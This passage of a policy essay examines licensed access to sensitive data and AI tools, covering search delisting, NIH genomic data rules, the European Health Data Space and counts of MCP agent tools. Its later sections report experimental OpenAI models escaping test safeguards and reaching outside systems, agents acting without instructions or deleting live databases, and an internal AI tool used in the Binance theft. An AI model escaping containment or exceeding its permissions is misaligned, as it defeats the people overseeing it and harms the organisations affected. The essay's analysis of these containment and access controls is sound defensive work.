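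The Court agreed that the two could have different duties. A search engine's operator is itself a controller of personal data, and its results can assemble a profile of a person that no single page provides. It must therefore remove a result from searches for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, or has become so with time. The public's interest in finding the page can outweigh the person's right to have the result removed, particularly if the person has a role in public life.

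Anyone who wants a result removed first asks the search engine. Google's form requires the address of each page and a reason. The company's staff weigh the person's public role, the age and nature of the information, and the public's interest in it. If Google refuses, the person can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. In *TU and RE v. Google* (2022), the Court of Justice held that someone who calls a page false must supply the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. They do not need to win a court judgment against the publisher beforehand, and Google does not have to investigate the facts itself.

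Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, examined removal requests covering 3.2 million web addresses, or about 1,750 a day. Google removed a little under half of them. An operator can therefore make millions of case-by-case decisions about an index. It is unclear how many of Google's decisions were right, because many of the researchers worked for Google and outsiders cannot easily check individual decisions.

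The duty also has territorial limits. France's data protection authority fined Google €100,000 in 2016 for not removing results from all versions of its search engine. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. Google must remove the results from the versions for all EU countries and take measures that prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding them through other versions. National authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

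Even when a search engine removes a page from all results for a person's name, the page stays online. Readers can still find it through the newspaper's website, a search engine that has received no request, or a search that does not use the name. This compromise lets the newspaper keep its archive while making the person harder to look up. It would work poorly for a stolen claims file or a dangerous laboratory method, because one determined reader may be enough to cause harm.

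Applying delisting to AI systems would raise two further difficulties. First, the right applies to searches for a name, but a retrieval system that searches by meaning might find Costeja's notices from a question about an auction and a town. The operator would have to remove the notices from the index or check every answer for a connection to him. Second, the model might have memorized the notices during training.

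Another difference is that Google receives removal requests at one address, whereas many organisations run private collections of documents that their AI systems search. A person may not know that an insurer's or employer's assistant can find an old document about them, and so not know whom to ask to remove it.

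## Existing licensing of access to sensitive databases

People can ask for a search result to be delisted only after they find it, whereas licensing requires an authority to approve both the user and the purpose before anyone may see the data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has licensed access to genetic data since 2007, long enough to show where licensing works and fails.

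### Who may download a genome

GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit for Congress, counts 28 repositories of individual-level human genetic data that NIH maintains or supports. NIH restricts access to 21 of them. Researchers remove names before they deposit the data, but NIH acknowledges that advanced techniques might still identify some participants.

Committees of federal employees decide who gets access, partly by comparing the proposed research with what the participants consented to. They received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78 percent. An applicant must be a permanent employee at the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist, and an official who can legally bind the institution must sign too.

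Under the NIH Data Use Certification Agreement, researchers promise to use the data only for the project they described, not to try to identify participants, and to share the data only with people NIH has approved. They must report a breach within 24 hours. Access lasts one year, after which they must renew it or destroy every copy except an encrypted minimum needed to support published results. NIH posts each project's description and the researcher's name online, and may end the agreement at any time for any reason. These terms restrict what the data is used for and who receives it later, neither of which the hospital's corpus filter could check.

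Since 25 January 2025, users have also had to meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) reported that more than 25 internal teams were working on the 110 controls involved in the new rules. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) reports that the standard has prompted workarounds. A small university may find it harder to comply than a large one, even if its researchers are equally trustworthy.

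### How NIH finds out about misuse

NIH examines applicants much more closely than it monitors them after approval. Most repositories let approved researchers download the files, so NIH cannot see the queries they then run. GAO found that NIH does not proactively audit whether users encrypt the data or restrict physical access to their servers. NIH learns of violations from annual reports, researchers who report themselves, and whistleblowers.

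The recorded violation rate is very low. According to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, the agency had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or 0.1 percent, by July 2018. GAO lists another 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, ten of which were only missing citations. The rest included seven projects outside the approved request, seven security breaches and three cases of access by unapproved users. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases. But the scheme relies on users to report themselves, so it will miss violations that users want to hide, and the true rate could be much higher.

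McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, describes a case that the application process failed to catch. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for data on about 9,500 children, saying he was researching differences between men and women. A collaborator had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing intelligence between races, and in 2019 the group published such a comparison. NIH ordered Pesta to stop and began an investigation. About a year later, while the investigation was still open, NIH approved his request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which covers more than 11,000 other children.

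In 2021 NIH suspended Pesta's access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. Pesta denies misleading the agency. He told university investigators that he had destroyed the data, but could not say for certain whether a collaborator had copied it from his home computer. The collaborator has continued to publish work citing the ABCD data.

The hospital could not detect the false purpose of the doctor with a flat to rent, and NIH could not detect one in a written application. Suspension stopped further downloads but could not retrieve any files already copied. McIntire also found that ChatGPT and Grok cite some of the group's papers. Conclusions drawn from licensed data can therefore reach AI systems through the open web, where the licence has no effect.

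Recalling data works better when the people holding it cooperate. NIH (2018) describes a faulty dataset that 64 approved users had downloaded. Because the agency knew who they were, it was able to ask them to destroy their copies and the resulting analyses, and to confirm that they had.

One NIH programme, All of Us, avoids most of these downloads. Its researchers must analyse the data on a cloud platform, which automatically alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data or when an unauthorised researcher connects from abroad. The programme also conducts random audits. However, HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that NIH had not ensured that the organisation running the data centre limited users' access as the programme's policies required. Monitoring queries through a platform therefore still requires someone to supervise the platform's operator.

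### Why NIH also restricts the trained model

If a licence covered only the files, a researcher could train a model on restricted genomes, delete the files as promised, and publish weights from which someone else could extract parts of the genomes.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) closed this gap on 28 March 2025. It treats generative models that approved users develop from the data, including the weights, as "Data Derivatives", which the agreement already restricts. Researchers may still train such models with NIH's approval. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes, though they may ask to renew the project. Entering restricted data in a prompt to a public AI tool also violates the agreement.

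NIH restricts every generative model trained on its data, whether or not the model has memorised any of it, and so avoids the European dispute over whether a model contains personal data. This makes the rule simple to apply, but it also restricts harmless models and makes published results harder to check. AMIA (2026), an association for medical informatics, has asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

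In effect, NIH has attached a rule about model weights to a data access licence. It knows who received the data and can refuse their next request if they share a model, but detecting the sharing is no easier than with other weights. NIH intended these limits to apply until it issued further guidance, and in mid-2025 it asked researchers how to reduce leakage from models.

Database operators can also protect data by answering queries without releasing it. Many genetic tests read only some positions in a genome, and an imputation server estimates the rest by comparing the positions that were read with a reference collection of genomes. As NIH (2025) explains in a draft policy, the researcher uploads genotypes to a secure server, which encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days. The researcher never receives the reference genomes, so the process resembles a tool call to a restricted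 dataset.

Repeated answers can still reveal something about the underlying data. The draft would let approved researchers operate such a server only if they protect it against known attacks and a federal agency funds or operates it. NIH accepted responses to the draft until 18 March 2026 and compiled them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

### The European Health Data Space

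The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space makes controlled environments the general rule for reusing health data. It entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its detailed rules on research and other reuse have no enforcement record because they do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, they begin to apply in March 2029 for most data and in March 2031 for the remaining categories, including genomic data.

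A European Union regulation requires each member state to name at least one health data access body by 26 March 2027. These bodies will issue permits to use health data for listed purposes, which include training, testing and evaluating AI systems as part of health research. The regulation forbids permit holders from using the data for advertising, for developing weapons, or for decisions that exclude people from insurance or change their premiums.

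The regulation also requires hospitals and other data holders to supply the requested data, normally within three months. A holder that deliberately obstructs access may face a fine for each day of delay. The access body decides who may use the data, so a hospital cannot reserve its records for a favoured company. This resembles the rule suggested earlier to stop platforms from choosing which AI agents to admit.

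Users will work in secure processing environments and may not download personal data. The access bodies can audit what users do there. They must also publish each permit or refusal within 30 working days, including the reasons for any refusal. If a user breaks the rules, the access body can revoke the permit, stop the processing and exclude the user for up to five years. Fines for the most serious breaches, such as extracting personal data or trying to identify patients, can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

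The article on users' duties does not mention model weights, but it requires published results to contain only anonymous data. If a researcher wants to take a trained model out of the environment, the access body will probably have to decide whether the model is anonymous, which reopens the dispute over whether weights contain personal data. Under the European approach, the access body could release harmless models that NIH would require researchers to destroy, but it would need the expertise to test them.

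### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

A US Justice Department rule issued in January 2025 restricts where data may go, rather than licensing the users of a particular database. It is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and further duties to check business partners and conduct audits followed on 6 October.

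The rule covers transactions that give those countries, or companies and people linked to them, access to data above certain thresholds, such as the human genomes of more than 100 people. It prohibits some transactions and allows others, such as certain employment contracts, if the American company meets security requirements. The Department can license exceptions. Wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

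In one of the Department's examples, a chatbot trained on bulk health data can reproduce that data in its answers. A company that knows or should know this and sells subscriptions to people covered by the restrictions may be selling access to the data as well as to the chatbot. The Department thus treats a model as a possible means of access to data but, unlike NIH, considers whether the model can actually reveal the data.

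GAO notes that the rule exempts transactions under federal grants and contracts, which could have left much publicly funded research outside it. NIH partly filled this gap on 4 April 2025, when it began barring institutions in the same six countries from its restricted repositories (*Implementation Update*, 2025). NIH (2025) set further standards for the repositories, which took effect in stages between September 2025 and February 2026.

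A ban by country depends on knowing where a user is. McIntire reports that in 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained data from the ABCD Study by faking an affiliation with an American university. A user's location would be harder to check if an AI agent connected through an American account on behalf of somebody else.

### Graded levels for dangerous biological data

These schemes mainly protect the privacy of the people the data describe. Viruses don't need that protection, and NIH's draft would remove non-human data from its genomic policy. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., *Science*, 2026) proposes a separate system for data that could help an AI model learn to design dangerous pathogens.

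The five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, are modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A dataset's level depends on how much it could contribute to a dangerous capability, such as predicting or generating more transmissible variants of a pandemic virus. Higher levels would have stricter controls, and newly created data would have its own governance process. Most biological data would stay open. Briefly's *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts* explains that the main concern is data linking a virus's genetics to traits such as transmissibility or immune evasion.

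Grading data by capability is harder than listing dangerous pathogens. A committee can look up a virus on a list, but to grade a dataset it has to predict what a future model could learn from it, perhaps in combination with other data. Lawfare discussed this challenge with two people who helped write the proposal. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a database for trusted users but no way to decide which data belong in it, which the levels would also provide.

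NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) similarly proposes matching access to a tool's risk and verifying that users are legitimate. The user check would not cover tools whose weights are already public.

In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher praises both proposals but questions how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Laboratories then needed to learn quickly how the new virus spread and evaded immunity, which is the kind of information the proposal would protect. A scheme could include an emergency procedure, but somebody would have to approve users within hours or days. Managed access also costs money to maintain, and academic committees give researchers little credit for providing it.

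European law may conflict with the levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. The Health Data Space regulation requires holders to make data on pathogens that affect human health available for reuse, and it requires holders of non-personal health data to provide unrestricted access through trusted open databases. Both provisions might cover some of the data that the levels are meant to protect, in which case Europe would need an exception before adopting them.

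In the United States, the obstacle may be political. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the Trump administration's "move fast" agenda and its Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. In principle, a government could do both by grading data before training on it, but grading would take time.

### What makes licensed access workable

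NIH can control access to genomes because relatively few institutions hold them, most of the restricted data are not available elsewhere, and users must identify themselves. The table shows how these conditions apply to other data and tools.

| Data or tool | Few holders | Hard to get elsewhere | Identified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer's claims files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New data on virus traits | Probably | Until somebody publishes them | If the holder requires it |
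| Published biology papers | No | No | Seldom |
| Ordinary web pages | No | No | Seldom |
| Web search | Few large indexes | Partly | Often, for paid services |
| Email | No | No | Sometimes |
| Payments from a bank account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New biological data may meet the conditions better than existing data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, notes that high-quality, well-organised datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. The most useful new data might therefore come from a small number of laboratories, which a regulator could reach before they publish it.

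Web text meets almost none of the conditions for licensing access. An authority could license the few companies that run large search indexes, but an agent that already knew a page's address could open it without searching. Licensing is better suited to private archives that subscribers can search but not download, because a publisher can identify subscribers and suspend an account.

Licensing a tool is more likely to work when its function depends on something that only the operator controls. A programmer can replace a licensed calculator or file converter with free software, and can send email through another provider. But a payment has to come from an account that a bank controls, so licensing the payment service can work even when anyone can copy the code that calls it.

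The hospital's literature index contains both unpublished measurements of how mutations change a virus and papers already in public libraries. A licence could protect the measurements if the hospital kept them on its own server and answered approved queries. For the papers, it would mostly delay the virologists who applied for it.

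## Observation of deployed systems and incidents

Nobody keeps a register of the tools that AI agents use like the one NIH publishes of the researchers it approves. A legislator who wanted to license some of those tools would first have to find out which exist. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between its release in November 2024 and February 2026, the largest such collection so far. Stein works at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

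### A count of public tools

Stein collected 73,338 candidates from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and from GitHub projects that mentioned MCP servers and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). Stein then removed documentation and unrelated code with the help of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept only the 19,388 servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools.

The same model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do:

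- **Perception tools** read data, for example by searching a database or the web.
- **Reasoning tools** process information, as a calculator or a planning aid does.
- **Action tools** change something outside the agent, such as a file, a mailbox or a bank balance.

The model also judged whether each server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's service, or a general one, such as a browser that can visit any site. It then matched each tool to one of 18,796 tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. That list is too long for a single prompt, so the model chose first among 12 broad fields, then about 33 groups of tasks within that field, and then about 47 tasks within that group.

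Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning labelled 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81 percent of the time when choosing between perception, reasoning and action, and 78 percent of the time when choosing a broad field. The distinction between narrow and general environments was less reliable. The six people who judged it agreed with the model 72 percent of the time and often disagreed with one another (a kappa of 0.3).

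### From reading to acting

Stein estimated use from monthly download figures on NPM and PyPI, the two registries from which programmers usually install such software. These figures covered 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over sixteen months. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 percent.

Tools that operate a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the increase. General-purpose servers grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and 94 percent of those general-purpose downloads were of servers that can take actions. This complicates access rules because a law can name a function that transfers money, but an agent with a browser can reach the same account through the bank's website.

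The percentages are based on downloads, not tool calls. The study counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a browser server bundles 20 tools, 15 of which take actions, and a literature server has a single search tool. If a developer installs each once, the method records 15 action uses out of 21, or 71 percent, even if the agent only searches the literature. Part of the rise could therefore come from action tools arriving in larger bundles. A few servers also dominate the totals (on NPM, 13 account for 79 percent of downloads), so misclassifying one could change the trend. Action tools made up only 36 percent of the tools in the collection when counted by publication instead of downloads.

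Software development and other IT work accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service account for 18 percent of the tools but 5 percent of downloads. Healthcare has 1,642 tools, less than 1 percent of the total, and these tend to support the less consequential parts of medical work, such as processing an image rather than authorising a prescription.

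These shares partly reflect who downloads packages. An employee who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot downloads nothing from NPM or PyPI. The figures also omit servers a company runs remotely, copies it keeps on a private mirror, and tools it writes for its own use. The hospital's link to its patient records would probably be such a private tool. Public repositories therefore show least about the systems that an access rule for sensitive records would cover. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do and thinks the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

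### Whether a regulator could monitor tools this way

The study grew partly out of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which wanted to detect early signs of agents making payments. The model graded each server on a five-point scale: no payment function, viewing payment information, requesting a payment, paying through another company such as PayPal, and paying directly. The number of public servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found a trend toward direct payments in cryptocurrency, which are hard to reverse.

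The main advantage of this kind of monitoring is speed. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, about four months before Anthropic offered one in Claude and eight months before OpenAI did in ChatGPT. The data are public, and software can collect them automatically. A survey of regulated companies can show who uses a tool and for what, but it may come months or years later. Stein recommends tool counts for early scanning, followed by interviews, surveys and usage data from the companies that run models.

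A regulator could also use the count to identify some of the parties to approach. Registered companies, including PayPal, Stripe and Google, publish servers that account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads (about 58 percent). If a regulator wanted payment tools to require proof of who sent an agent, it could start with the companies behind the most popular ones. It would learn much less about deployers, because PyPI's figures include the country where a server was downloaded (the United States in about half of cases) but not the organisation or the purpose.

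The download count also would not reveal a breach. An insurer's assistant could use a lawful database tool to show an officer the wrong claim without changing the count. An inspector needs the insurer's access permissions and logs to detect that.

The method may also stop working if AI agents begin to write tools as they need them, because they may never publish those tools. AI coding agents visibly helped build 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. The growth of browser tools is another difficulty, because an observer cannot infer the task from the name of a general-purpose tool. Stein suggests monitoring the instructions that developers publish for combining such tools, because these instructions are often specific to one kind of work.

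### What the protocol leaves to the deployer

A list of tools shows the most an agent could do, while the deployer's settings determine what it may do without asking. MCP standardises the call but has no view on whether a trainee should be able to change a claim. Suppose the insurer connects a server with one tool that reads claims and another that updates them. The insurer still has to decide:

- which staff may use each tool, and for which claims
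- whether a person must approve an update
- how many steps the agent may take before somebody checks its work
- whose credentials it uses

Deployers can make these access decisions without leaving a public trace. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a settings file that permits or blocks particular tools, and users can switch off its requests for permission. One of Stein's example servers takes the private key to a digital wallet during set-up and can then send payments without further approval. Whoever supplies the key makes the access decision, perhaps while testing a prototype.

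Authentication is equally hard to see from outside. Download figures do not show whether a remote server asks callers for credentials, or whether a deployer gave its agent a read-only account or an administrator account. An authority would have to test the server or ask its operator.

Stein cites a 2025 survey by Pan and others of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had agents in use. It found that 68 percent deployed agents restrictively, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This suggests that limits are common, but the survey relies on developers' own reports, and a limit on steps does not restrict which files an agent can open within those steps.

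Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, to stay away from some or all of a site. The file does not block crawlers that ignore it. A site's operator can check compliance by comparing the file with the server's logs, but only for crawlers that identify themselves, because a crawler that presents itself as an ordinary browser looks like a human reader. Any measured compliance rate is therefore more accurate for crawlers that identify themselves than for the rest.

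### Banks and the agents in their customers' accounts

American banks have the same difficulty with agents, although their customers must log in. In October 2026, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that major banks had detected outside agents working inside customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so this breaks the bank's rules even with the customer's consent.

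When an AI agent logs in to a customer's account, the bank sees a valid login. According to Mills, many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed what the agent did, and one executive said it was hard to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had gained access on its own. A rule that admitted only agents with the customer's consent would be difficult to enforce, because the bank would have to recognise the agent and verify the consent.

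Several banks have responded with broader limits, with Morgan Stanley beginning to block third-party agents and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricting them. There is limited evidence that these agents have misbehaved. Some banks reportedly tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions, but a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". A bank's legal right to exclude an agent that its customer has authorised may be as uncertain as Amazon's.

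Most banks now offer outside agents read-only access or are moving toward it, as they already do for budgeting programs such as Quicken. This is more promising than a ban. The bank's server blocks any transfer, however the agent words the request, so the bank does not need to judge what the customer intended. Read-only access also gives customers a reason to stop sharing passwords. It does not protect privacy, since an agent that can read a statement can still pass it on.

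### Banks and their own agents

Banks have more control over the agents they run themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) describes new limits at several large and mid-sized banks. The banks acted after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test's safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data) and other organisations.

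According to four people familiar with the matter, some banks are limiting what their internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two of the people said that banks are giving agents fewer credentials, keeping test environments apart from daily operations, and managing agents through existing identity and access programmes. One added that banks limit how long an agent can keep working, keep passwords and records out of its reach, and prepare to continue without it if they have to shut it down.

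Two of these measures deal with the problem of speed. A time limit takes effect without anyone having to notice a problem and decide to revoke a credential. A plan for working without the agent makes that decision easier for a bank, which may otherwise hesitate to stop an agent it depends on for daily business.

The banks were worried about how models behave, but they responded by changing permissions, which they can enforce whether or not they can alter the model. Supervisors may reinforce this approach. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that American and European banking regulators are scrutinising agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. But a few anonymous accounts of new controls don't show how many banks have adopted them or how well they work.

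### OpenAI and the live internet

A developer can also restrict access before it deploys a model. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI described the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

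OpenAI could act alone because it controlled the model, the machines and the network. In the insurer's case, those might belong to three different companies. The new limit is also simple to state. If training may not use the live internet at all, any outside connection is a breach, and an inspector does not have to ask which sites the model visited or why. But a rule this simple would not suit most deployed assistants, which people use because they can search, write and send.

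The figure of 35 seconds covers only the last part of a response. In full,

time exposed = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

A fast halt helps little if nobody notices the problem for a week. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself, so a regulator would have to see a halt order carried out before relying on it. But few deployers have announced any such figure for their tools, and an access rule could require one.

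### The Binance theft

The time taken to notice an attack mattered most at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from it. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the charge. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. The attackers compromised employees' computers over five months. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.

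Binance should have been able to protect the money by controlling the credentials that let staff reach its wallet systems. It could revoke them, and when it detected an infected computer in June, it replaced the machine and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what he worked on and with whom, and a reset could not undo that. In October they controlled the developers' systems for nine days before the theft. Once it began, they emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

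Afterwards, only some of the money could be stopped. The issuers of dollar tokens such as USDT and USDC can block any wallet that holds them. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main withdrawals and that Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) puts the total frozen within an hour of the alarm at more than $2.3 billion. According to Constantin, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, some 45 percent of what the thieves took.

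Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so no company could freeze the thieves' remaining holdings in those two currencies, which TRM Labs put at about $2.4 billion on 31 October. Tether and Circle, by contrast, kept the power to freeze every token they had issued and could use it within the hour. Published model weights are like bitcoin in that nobody keeps such a power over them after release.

Binance seems to have been slower than the issuers. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, although most of the money was taken in the first 20 minutes or so. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, adds that the exchange has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the credentials linked to the affected engineers.

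In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack, which exposed failures in workplace AI security. It is hard to tell how much the tools contributed, because the attackers also had a compromised computer and stolen credentials. A rule on model weights would probably have changed little, since Binance had installed the tools for its own staff. Separating such tools from critical systems, as the banks are now doing, addresses the danger more directly, but it would have helped only to the extent that the attackers had no other route.

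### Why incident reports overrepresent failures

Binance also said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, which hardly anyone outside the company would have heard about if the theft had not prompted a report. Nobody investigates when a permission check refuses a request and the agent gets an error message, but journalists and regulators want an explanation when the check fails and money disappears. A collection of incident reports therefore consists almost entirely of cases in which a limit failed or was missing.

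Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times the limits faced a real test. One theft and 57 stopped threats don't establish a rate of one in 58, because the count is the company's own, the threats may have differed greatly in seriousness, and the single failure cost $6.3 billion. The three incidents in the news also don't show how many companies run such tools, since newspapers would report the same three whether there were thirty companies or thirty thousand.

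Incidents also come disproportionately from agents with broad permissions. Stein mentions deployed agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and points out that they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. An agent with read-only access might make the same error of judgment but only give a bad answer. This is some evidence that restricting tools limits damage, but the press rarely covers mistakes by restricted agents, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how much damage the restrictions prevent.

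Incident reports have the opposite bias for breaches that nobody notices. A stolen billion is obvious, but an officer who reads a neighbour's claim leaves the file unchanged. Companies may also not disclose leaks unless the law requires it. Incident reports thus overstate how often limits fail among the cases people hear about, and may understate how often private information reaches the wrong person. A random sample of ordinary logs would give a better estimate of both, provided that gateways record refused calls as well as allowed ones.
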